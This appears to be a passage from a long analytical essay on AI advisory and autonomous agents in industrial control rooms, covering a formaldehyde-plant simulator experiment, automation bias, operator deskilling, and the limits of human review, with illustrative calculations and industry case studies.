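This doesn't prove that there was no benefit. The average response was 108 seconds faster with suggestions, but there were so few participants, and their times varied so much, that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 seconds slower to 240 seconds faster. The reaction times are also ambiguous. A t-test, which compares averages, would give a p-value of about 0.01 for the printed figures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a rank test, which ignores how far an extreme value lies from the others, and got 0.14. The difference in average reaction time may therefore come mainly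 from a few people without suggestions who reacted very late.

The advice was also harder to follow in this scenario. Abbas and colleagues show that the agent's suggested cooling temperature for the reactor kept rising and falling, so a participant who wanted to follow it had to keep entering new values, which is harder for a person who is also answering alarms than for software. On average, participants deviated further from the agent's suggested settings in this scenario and opened more written procedures.

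The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but according to Amazu and colleagues, they all kept dealing with other alarms too. If a direct instruction from a supervisor can't keep people's attention on one problem, a suggestion on the screen may not help much.

### Whether the plant was safer

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better "overall performance" with suggestions in the first two scenarios (p < 0.005 and p < 0.05) and no difference in the third. This grade is essentially another measure of speed, because it depends only on how long participants took to clear the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter are graded optimal, the next quarter good and the rest poor, so about half get a poor grade however well everyone does.

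Abbas and colleagues also found that the outcomes (air in the tank, a plant shutdown, an overheated reactor or a safe state) were nearly the same in both groups. This matters more to a plant owner than reaction time, because reacting three minutes sooner has little value if the plant would have stayed safe anyway.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement in safety. If suggestions raised the share of people who keep the plant safe from 80% to 90%, failures would halve, but an experiment would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Abbas and colleagues also averaged the consequences over the scenarios, so a benefit in the first two could have cancelled out harm in the third.

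### Discrepancies between the reports

Abbas and colleagues published a preprint in February 2024 and a journal version that September. Both versions contain some internal inconsistencies and conflict in places with the paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

| | Mietkiewicz and colleagues | Abbas and colleagues, preprint | Abbas and colleagues, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 (23 and 25) | 47, but groups of 23 and 25 | 47, but groups of 23 and 25 |
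| Overall performance | Better with suggestions | Results: better without; discussion: better with | Better with suggestions |
| Consequences | Not compared | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |
| Situation awareness | Self-rated: no difference; probed: lower | Abstract: higher; results: lower | Abstract: higher; results: lower |

The most puzzling of these is the reversal in overall performance. Abbas and colleagues write in the preprint's results that the group without suggestions scored higher, but in the journal version they write that the group with suggestions did. Possibly a low number meant good performance in the preprint's data, and the researchers noticed this later. The journal version is probably correct because it is consistent with the faster times.

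The claim about situation awareness in both versions' abstracts is wrong, or at least not supported by the results. It is the opposite of the experiment's result.

### Workload

After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. The overall index, which is the average of the six, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59).

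Of the six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with suggestions (p = 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the test). But if suggestions had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The result is plausible, since a clear instruction can spare people a frustrating search, but it needs to be replicated.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that suggestions noticeably reduce workload. Besides frustration, they point to a lower heart rate, measured with smartwatches on 14 people without suggestions and 17 with them. The p-value was 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another. Resting heart rates vary a lot from person to person, and they acknowledge that they did not correct for this. A few people with low resting heart rates in the group with suggestions could have produced the difference.

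The watches also measured the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises when people sweat under stress. Abbas and colleagues found slightly higher values with suggestions, but that difference wasn't significant either. Together, the measurements give no good reason to think that the suggestions changed the overall workload much in either direction.

### Two measures of situation awareness

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. The experiment's two measures of it gave different results.

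The first was a questionnaire after each scenario, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Participants rate ten items from 1 to 7, and the usual score combines them as

$$SA = U - (D - S),$$

where $U$ is the sum of the ratings for understanding, $D$ the demand that the situation places on attention, and $S$ the attention that the person has available. For example, ratings of 14 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply give 14 − (12 − 18) = 20. Abbas and colleagues print a different formula, in which understanding itself equals demand minus supply, but this is probably a slip. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the ten ratings separately and found no significant difference in any of them.

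Self-ratings are weak evidence because people who have overlooked something usually don't know it. Someone who followed every suggestion without looking at the tank could honestly report a good understanding of the situation.

The second method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), avoids this by asking people about the plant while they work. Participants answered three questions per scenario, which gave scores for monitoring, planning and intervention. With suggestions, the monitoring score, the intervention score and the overall index were significantly lower. The planning score was slightly lower, but not significantly.

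The two groups answered different questions, which weakens this evidence that suggestions reduce awareness. According to the list given by Amazu and colleagues, the first question asked participants without suggestions which alarm they needed to check first and why, while it asked those with suggestions what the decision support system was about. The second asked participants without suggestions why the low-pressure alarm was active and what they intended to do, and those with suggestions what the suggestion concerned and whether it was clear. A participant in the group with suggestions who understood the tank perfectly but had ignored the suggestion box could do badly on both questions.

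The two groups also answered at different times. People without suggestions answered at around 6, 8 and 12 minutes. People with suggestions answered right after specific actions, sometimes as early as the second minute, when they had seen less of the fault develop.

Different wording can't easily explain the whole result, though. Everyone answered the same third question, which asked what would change in the plant after the participant's action. If the intervention score comes from this question, as its position suggests, people with suggestions did worse even when the wording was identical. They may have known which value to set without knowing what it would do.

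The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. During critical alarms, people with suggestions looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures, and they opened fewer displays of plant sections. But people who fix a fault quickly also have less reason to open other displays. Awareness probably did drop, but the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much. Researchers could get one by asking both groups the same questions about the plant at the same times.

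### Why closer followers seemed to understand more

The group that had suggestions had lower SPAM scores overall than the group without them. Within the group that had them, operators whose settings were closest to the agent's tended to score higher, which could give the impression that following the agent improves awareness. An example with invented numbers shows how both results can occur together.

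| Participants | Awareness without suggestions | Awareness with suggestions | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 4.5 | 4.0 | 90% |
| Less skilled | 3.5 | 3.0 | 60% |

Here, suggestions lower every participant's awareness by half a point. But among participants who receive suggestions, those who follow more of them score one point higher on awareness, because skilled participants understand the plant better and also recognise good advice more often.

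Cause and effect could also run the other way. A participant who understands that the tank is losing nitrogen can see why 5.6 m³/h makes sense and is more likely to set it. The questions probably add to the correlation too, since two of the three were about the suggestion, and people who had read it closely enough to follow it already knew the answers.

Chance is another possible explanation. Abbas and colleagues compared dozens of measurements from a small group, and some will be correlated by accident. They tried to correct for this by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0019, which allows for about 26 tests. But 26 variables form 325 pairs, and the same correction for 325 tests would give a threshold of about 0.00015. The significant results they describe concern speed, alarms, task load and trust, not awareness.

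Researchers would have to vary how much people follow the agent to find out whether following it affects awareness. For example, they could randomly assign some participants to carry out every suggestion and others to check the tank display first.

### How much the learning agent added

None of the four groups received the influence diagram's advice without the agent's exact numbers, so the full dataset can't separate their contributions either.

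The closest thing to a comparison comes from Abbas and colleagues, who singled out two participants. One read the suggested steps but paid little attention to the exact number, and the other used both. The first recovered faster and performed better overall, while the second had better situation awareness but more serious consequences. This is no evidence that the number helps, but two people are far too few to show that it is useless.

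A larger experiment could add one feature at a time. One group would have only the procedures, another would also get an early warning, a third would get the diagram's diagnosis and interval, and a fourth would get the complete suggestion. The early warning could include a link to the right procedure. Amazu and colleagues found that participants sometimes opened the wrong procedure because they misread an alarm's name, and recommend that double-clicking an alarm open its procedure. If this link removed most of the difference in reaction time, a plant could get much of the benefit without a learning agent.

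The effect of the exact number would be the hardest to measure. Response times with suggestions had a standard deviation of about 170 seconds in the first two scenarios. If people responded 20 seconds faster because they didn't have to choose a value between 4 and 7, researchers would need more than 1,100 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be better to have each person work with and without the number, in random order, or to measure how far the tank pressure strays from its target.

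### Other experiments with advice

Advice without reinforcement learning can produce similar gains. Hsieh, Hwang and colleagues (2012) tested a system that helps nuclear power plant operators find the right procedure for an abnormal situation. It filters out irrelevant alarms using a database of symptoms and fixed rules. According to Abbas and colleagues, the 32 graduate students in the study made 25% fewer errors, decided in 25% less time and reported less mental workload. The students first had to pass a qualification test, so they were probably better prepared than participants with an hour of training. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the study didn't measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether the gain had the same drawback.

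Kang and Lee (2022) developed another rule-based system, for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency. In scenario tests, it reduced the number of tasks by 95%. This figure measures how much work the software takes over, so although it sounds far more impressive than the results from the formaldehyde plant, it doesn't show whether people make better decisions about the remaining tasks. According to Abbas and colleagues, Kang and Lee also see a need for rigorous checks of the system's effectiveness.

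Help from software doesn't seem to always lower awareness. In the earlier experiment on levels of automation, participants were more aware but performed hardly better when software chose between the options, which is almost the reverse of the formaldehyde result. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but one possible reason is that people used the time they saved differently. Someone who no longer has to compare options can watch the plant or just wait for the next suggestion.

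The wildfire game by Straitouri and colleagues did use reinforcement learning and showed a clear benefit, but it restricted what players could do instead of advising them.

### Students and professional operators

Professional operators could benefit less than students because they already know many of the procedures and recognise common faults quickly. They might also be better at noticing a bad suggestion, but this experiment could hardly test that because its suggestions were nearly always right. On the other hand, they may have more attention for the advice because they don't have to search for the right display.

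In the experiment, Abbas and colleagues observed that participants more familiar with industry tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the suggestions. But participants who said they knew control rooms well rated the system as more helpful. These self-ratings came from a small group of mostly students, so we can infer little from them about operators with twenty years' experience.

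Professional operators followed an agent's advice at the ENEOS column and the Osaka boiler. Neither account compares similar operators with and without suggestions under the same conditions, so neither shows whether the suggestions improved performance. A plant with a training simulator could run such a comparison with its own crews, using faults they haven't practised and counting how often they keep the simulated plant within its limits.

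## Does the operator's final say amount to real control?

In advisory mode, the agent's suggestions affect the plant only if the operator acts on them. A common objection is that the agent may still make the decision in practice, because people control a decision only if they could have decided differently for a good reason. By this argument, an operator needs time to check a suggestion, information that doesn't come from the agent, enough skill to find a better action, and the freedom to refuse. An operator who lacks any of these carries out the decision without really controlling it, and advice can erode each of them.

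*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem for people such as judges and doctors, who can remain responsible for the final decision while the software changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel. The argument is hard to fault in principle. How far it applies to control rooms depends on how much advice weakens each condition for real control, and much of the evidence on this comes from other kinds of work.

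### Time to check

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, that if a computer decides faster and considers more variables than a person does, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should prevail if engineers installed the computer because that judgement wasn't good enough.

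Bainbridge had in mind automation that acts on its own, but an advisory agent waits for the operator's answer, although some faults develop too fast to allow that. To answer well, the operator has to know what the plant has been doing, which takes time to learn. She notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who is dealing with a reactor alarm when a suggestion about the methanol tank appears may have one minute to judge it.

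Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. They were labelling data, but refusing a suggestion in a control room also takes effort, because the operator then has to work out another remedy.

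The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on advice under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it. Bainbridge quotes an older observation that people left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. A busy operator may therefore reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice.

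### Information from outside the agent

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. With the faulty pressure gauge on the methanol tank, that would mean adding nitrogen without checking a second gauge. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't report it. If the tank has a leak that isn't in the influence diagram, the operator may take the empty suggestion box as a sign that all is well. The right to refuse suggestions doesn't protect against errors of omission, because in those cases the software hasn't suggested anything.

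Automation bias seems to be weaker in people who know the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many participants in the nine were online workers judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Seven of the thirteen studies gave experts a task from their own work. Four of those seven found no bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it.

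Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors who used AI for diagnosis. People reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer, and wrong advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this requirement a vague recognition of human fallibility, and the findings on doctors suggest that it may not achieve much on its own.

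The participants who received suggestions in the formaldehyde experiment probably understood less of what was happening, but most of them were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The crews worked through procedures with different amounts of help from software. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

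This contradicts the "lumberjack" model, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to the model, more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom had supported the model with a meta-analysis of 18 studies, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They object that the software in the nuclear experiment never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant failed, which was the kind of problem the software was there to help with. They also argue that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what those readings were at the time. With only eight crews per condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

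The objection about the software matters most for an advisory agent. The experiment shows that trained crews can use reliable help without losing track of the plant, but it doesn't show whether they would notice wrong advice. The meta-analysis doesn't settle this either, since Wickens and colleagues concede that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

### Skill that fades

An operator who rejects a suggestion needs a better idea. Bainbridge points out that experienced operators change a process with few actions and bring it smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth. Without practice, experienced operators gradually lose this skill. They also get worse at diagnosis, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Someone following advice also gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". In advisory mode, operators still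 enter the setpoints, so they will probably lose the ability to find a remedy before they lose the ability to carry it out.

Recent evidence about skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths called polyps and software marks possible ones on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures done before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% of those done afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients.

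In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
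| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies make skill loss plausible but uncertain, even in colonoscopy. It could be worse in a control room, because an operator may see a particular fault only once in several years, while these doctors examine patients all the time. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Studies that follow experienced people for a few months can't detect a loss between generations.

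### Blame without control

Operators can have the right to refuse and still feel unable to use it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. They evidently wanted to run the plant themselves but did so only when managers were absent.

Fear of blame can also discourage operators from refusing the agent's advice. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of a highly automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

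One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

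Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But according to Elish, managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe involved and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. To save time and money, workers had also cut corners when testing valves. The operators had full authority to override the automatic system and used it, but they lacked the information to use it well.

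Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how common such blame is. But an advisory agent could easily create the same problem. Unless the log links actions to the agent's suggestions, an operator who follows wrong advice appears to have chosen the action without it. Linking them makes an operator who refuses advice before an accident appear to have ignored a recommendation. An operator who expects harsher treatment for refusing has a reason to follow advice they doubt.

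### How much review adds

A simple calculation shows when the operator's review improves decisions. Let $e$ be the share of the agent's suggestions that are wrong. The operator rejects a share $d$ of the wrong suggestions and a share $f$ of the right ones, and then chooses an action that is wrong with probability $s$. The final error rate is

$$E = e(1-d) + s\,[\,e\,d + (1-e)f\,].$$

The first term covers wrong suggestions that the operator accepts, and the second covers the operator's own mistakes after a rejection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, the operator rejects 60% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones, and the operator's own choice after a rejection is wrong 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 50 are wrong, and the operator accepts 20 of those. They reject the other 30 and 95 right ones, then choose a wrong action in 25 of those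 125 cases. That makes 45 errors in total, or 4.5%, compared with 5% for the agent alone.

| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | – | – | 5.0% |
| Attentive operator | 60% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Less attentive operator | 40% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Operator who can't tell them apart | 10% | 10% | 6.5% |

If the operator rejects only 40% of wrong suggestions, the result is worse than if the plant had carried out everything the agent suggested. The break-even point is 47.5%. Even the attentive operator helps only slightly, because they prevent 24 errors but cause 19 new ones.

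Review is harder to justify when the agent is more accurate. If only 1% of its suggestions are wrong, review by an operator like the attentive one in the table raises the error rate to 2.5%, because there are few wrong suggestions to catch and many right ones to reject by mistake.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that all errors are equally costly, which is rarely true in a plant. Suppose an accepted wrong suggestion costs ten times as much as one of the operator's own mistakes, perhaps because it trips the plant while the operator's mistake only wastes steam. The less attentive operator then reduces the total cost by about a third, despite raising the error rate.

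The calculation also assumes that the operator's choice is equally reliable in every case, but faults that the agent gets wrong are probably hard for people too. If the attentive operator's choice is wrong half the time when the agent is wrong, the final error rate rises from 4.5% to 5.4%. The calculation also leaves out the time that review takes and assumes that the operator's skill stays the same.

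### Explanations and alternatives

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, and that they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. To help operators judge a suggestion, an explanation should therefore give them something to check, which "Low nitrogen flow, 94% confidence" does not. A better one would be "The flow is 1 m³/h although the controller is on automatic; compare the second pressure gauge." The second gauge matters because an explanation based on the same faulty reading as the suggestion would only make the mistake more convincing.

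*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three control-room simulator experiments on a related remedy, showing licensed nuclear crews what the automation is doing. In two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of individual controllers, interlocks and automatic programs. In the third, software took over whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear. An agent that proposes how to handle a fault is arguably closer to the third case, although it leaves the action to the operator.

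Results from other settings are also mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews experiments with military decision aids that showed more of their reasoning. Performance improved in some experiments but not others, and any gains in situation awareness were small. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara et al., 2021), people checked a more transparent aid less often and decided no more accurately. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett et al.), transparency improved accuracy, but letting people choose how much information they saw added no benefit.

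Showing several actions could make refusal easier, since the operator wouldn't have to come up with an alternative. The evidence for this comes from the wildfire game, where online players did slightly better than the agent when they chose among its best-rated options. In a control room, the options shouldn't all depend on the same diagnosis, because a choice between three nitrogen flows doesn't help if the pressure gauge is faulty. At least one option should make sense if the agent is wrong, such as keeping the present flow while someone checks the gauge.

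### Asking the operator first

Another remedy is to ask for the operator's own diagnosis before showing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions, though that evidence isn't from control rooms. After watching participants in the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu and colleagues similarly recommend holding suggestions back at first and encouraging operators to rely on their own judgement. They didn't test this, and their participants already had trouble when the suggestions seemed to conflict with the written procedures. Some then stopped using the suggestions altogether.

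The extra step should be short. In the earlier example of a pressure fault, the tank loses 400 pascals a minute, so it would lose 800 pascals while the operator spent two minutes writing out a diagnosis. Choosing between "valve", "supply", "gauge" and "don't know" might take 15 seconds, in which time the tank would lose 100 pascals. If the operator's answer differs from the agent's, the screen can show which reading would resolve the disagreement.

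Asking first could also make operators too attached to their own diagnosis. Suppose they rejected 60% of wrong suggestions instead of 40%, but also rejected 15% of right ones instead of 10%. With the other numbers from the calculation unchanged, the final error rate would rise from 5.3% to about 5.5%, despite the reduction in over-reliance. Any test of asking first should therefore include both right and wrong suggestions.

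### Keeping advice for busy periods

Amazu and colleagues also suggest that operators use the agent only when they can't solve the problem themselves or the usual methods take too long. This would leave them the ordinary cases to practise on. The idea is supported by a cockpit experiment Bainbridge cites, in which people did better without an autopilot when they had a single loop to control, and better with one in a more complex simulation. But unlike an autopilot, which takes over part of the work, an agent's suggestion gives operators more to read. The closest evidence from a simulated control room is the formaldehyde experiment, which found no significant benefit in the scenario with the most alarms.

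However, operators would then use the agent mainly when they have the least time to check it, and they would have little experience of when it tends to be wrong. A compromise would be to let operators call up the advice at any time but display it automatically only when alarms are frequent. On quiet shifts, they could then compare the advice with their own decisions.

### Practice without the agent

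Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers don't take that idea seriously. A simple simulator is enough to learn how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn quick, precise reactions. Training also can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators should practise general ways of solving problems as well as specific responses. Her paper reports no trial of these proposals. Neither colonoscopy study compared doctors who practised without the software with doctors who didn't, so those studies don't show whether such practice helps.

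A plant could test the idea cheaply by hiding the advice on randomly chosen quiet shifts. Operators would get practice, and engineers could see whether the operators' unaided performance was declining. The most important faults are too rare and too dangerous for this, so operators should practise handling them on a simulator. Bainbridge observes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. That spending may reduce the savings for a plant that buys an agent to cut the cost of skilled staff.

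### Protecting people who refuse

The attentive operator in the calculation improves the plant's decisions, even though 95 of the 125 suggestions they reject (76%) were right. In 76 of those 95 cases, the operator's own action was also right, so the refusal did no harm. A manager who looked only at the record of refusals might count all 95 as errors and mistakenly tell the operator to trust the agent more.

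A fair rule would judge a refusal by what the operator could have known at the time. After an accident, the investigation should apply the same standard to following bad advice as to refusing good advice. It should also examine the people who designed the agent, set its limits and decided how many operators work each shift. Elish's analysis of past accidents supports widening the investigation in this way, but it doesn't test whether such a rule would help operators make better decisions about when to refuse. That would be hard to study on a simulator because operators don't risk their jobs there.

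### Compared with what?

The objection is weaker if the alternative is an unaided operator in an emergency. The operators at Toledo had the final say over every valve, but during the alarm flood they lacked the time and information to use it well, so by the objection's standard they weren't in control either. An agent that linked the high-flow alarm to the open valve might have given them more control overall.

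Suppose that in an alarm flood an unaided operator chooses the wrong action 40% of the time. With an agent, the same operator rejects only 20% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones, and after rejecting a suggestion still chooses wrongly 40% of the time. If the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, the final error rate is 8.2%. If the agent also does worse in a flood and is wrong in 15% of cases, the rate rises to 16.6%, which is still less than half the unaided figure. In this example the operator has little control over the agent, but the plant is much better off than it would be without one.

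But that doesn't make the operator's review meaningful. Plants could test how well operators catch wrong suggestions by mixing them with right ones in simulator exercises. Bainbridge warns against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. Plants should therefore tell operators that the exercise contains planted errors. Operators will then be more alert than on a normal shift, so the results will somewhat overstate how well they usually catch errors.

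The exercise also has to be fairly large. If operators reject 30 of 50 wrong suggestions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, which includes the break-even point of 47.5%. If they reject 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%, which is above that point. The break-even point depends on other numbers that engineers would also have to estimate. But if operators reject wrong suggestions no more often than right ones, they are clearly not controlling the agent's decisions, even though they carry out every action themselves.

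## When should the agent act without asking?

An operator's approval is useful only if it comes early enough for the action to work. Suppose a plant will trip 240 seconds after a fault unless something changes. The agent takes 10 seconds to detect the fault, the operator takes 110 seconds to read and check the suggestion, and the plant takes 150 seconds to respond to the action. The approved action therefore takes effect after 270 seconds, 30 seconds too late. If the agent acts without asking, the action takes effect after 160 seconds, with 80 seconds to spare.

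Approval can work only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{plant}} < t_{\text{trip}}.$$

In this example, the operator has to decide within 80 seconds. Even if decisions took 70 seconds on average, about 37% of them would come too late, assuming a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 seconds.

### Ways to make time

Warning the operator earlier is an alternative to letting the agent act alone. If a forecast can give the warning 60 seconds earlier, the operator has 140 seconds to make a decision that takes 110, but there will be more false warnings.

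The operator can also approve an action in advance. Before a start-up, they might allow the agent to cut the feed by up to 10% if the pressure passes a certain value in the next four hours. This lets them decide while the plant is calm, but they have to judge a situation that hasn't happened yet. The permission should therefore lapse when the conditions they assumed no longer hold, for example if a pump goes out of service.

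The agent can also take a small action without asking, to give the operator more time, and ask before doing more. If a 5% cut in feed delays the trip by a minute, the operator can decide on the main action as usual.

Conventional protection may be simpler than any of these. A standby pump can start automatically when the pressure drops, without a learning agent, and sometimes the best response is to let the plant trip. If engineers understand a fault well enough to trust the agent's response to it, they can often write that response as a fixed rule, which is easier to test.

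Lack of time therefore justifies acting without asking only when the fault develops quickly, no earlier warning is possible, and the right response varies too much for a fixed rule. A trip must also be costly enough that avoiding it is worth the risk of a wrong action.

### Google's data centres

Companies have given software more authority mainly to save operators work. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a program that recommended settings for the cooling systems in Google's data centres. Staff checked the recommendations and carried them out. By August 2018, the program controlled the cooling directly at several data centres.

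Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that operators prompted the move to autonomous control. The system's recommendations had taught them some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

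The program that replaced the recommendations reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. At that rate, an operator who had to approve each decision would review 288 a day. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the program picks the combination that uses the least energy within the safety limits. This is closer to model predictive control with a learned model than to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

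The program discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. The data centre's control system then checks them against its own limits. Operators can switch from AI control to the conventional automatic rules at any time. Google also restricted the program to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

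Google says it moved from advice to direct control because of the operators' workload, and the reported savings don't show that direct control works better. DeepMind reported that its earlier work cut the cooling bill by 40%, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives about the same figure for the recommendations. Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. The baselines and the weather may differ, so these figures don't show that advice saved more, either.

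### Yokogawa's agent in Yokkaichi

Workload was also a reason to let the agent act without asking at the ENEOS Materials column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Adjusting its two valves every 15 minutes meant 48 rounds of adjustments in a twelve-hour shift. Neither PID control nor more advanced control had kept the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

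Yokogawa and JSR, the plant's owner at the time, checked the agent before it took over (Yokogawa, 2022). They compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They then checked it on live data and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the staff planned what to do if the agent malfunctioned. In January and February 2022, it controlled the column for 35 days without a break.

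According to Control Global's account, no operator took over during that time. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff remembers several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them nervous. They had a way to stop it but evidently weren't sure they were allowed to. The absence of takeovers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because operators may have wanted to intervene and held back. Before such a trial, a plant should tell its operators that they can switch the agent off without asking anyone.

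Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the agent after almost a year of tests. Yokogawa reported that the agent kept control stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant could be much smaller.

The company's accounts leave some doubt about how well the agent copes with changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In the later interview, the plant's staff mentioned a new version that started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if there was more than one shutdown, or if the old model would have worked but the new one was better. The ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that by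 2026 the agent had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases), about 5% less electricity and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. In November 2026, the company began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

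All of these figures come from companies that sell or use the system, not from independent measurements. The controlled live tests of cooling in two commercial buildings found much smaller savings. Those are different systems, but their results are a reason for some caution about figures of 30 or 40%.

### A reasoning model in abnormal situations

At Google and ENEOS, the software took over routine work. Alhazmi's August 2026 study challenges the operator's role more strongly because it deals with abnormal situations, which companies usually leave to people. Alhazmi tested a large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, with no special training for the task. The test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods.

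The model receives a summary of the plant's condition when a new alarm sounds, and otherwise every two hours. The summary includes the active alarms, the trends and the estimated time before each measurement reaches its limit. The model then returns a diagnosis from a list of twelve and a single action. It can

- change one of nine setpoints within fixed limits,
- switch on one of two protective functions that engineers have already built,
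- start one of four approved procedures, such as cutting production by 25%,
- do nothing, or
- shut the plant down.

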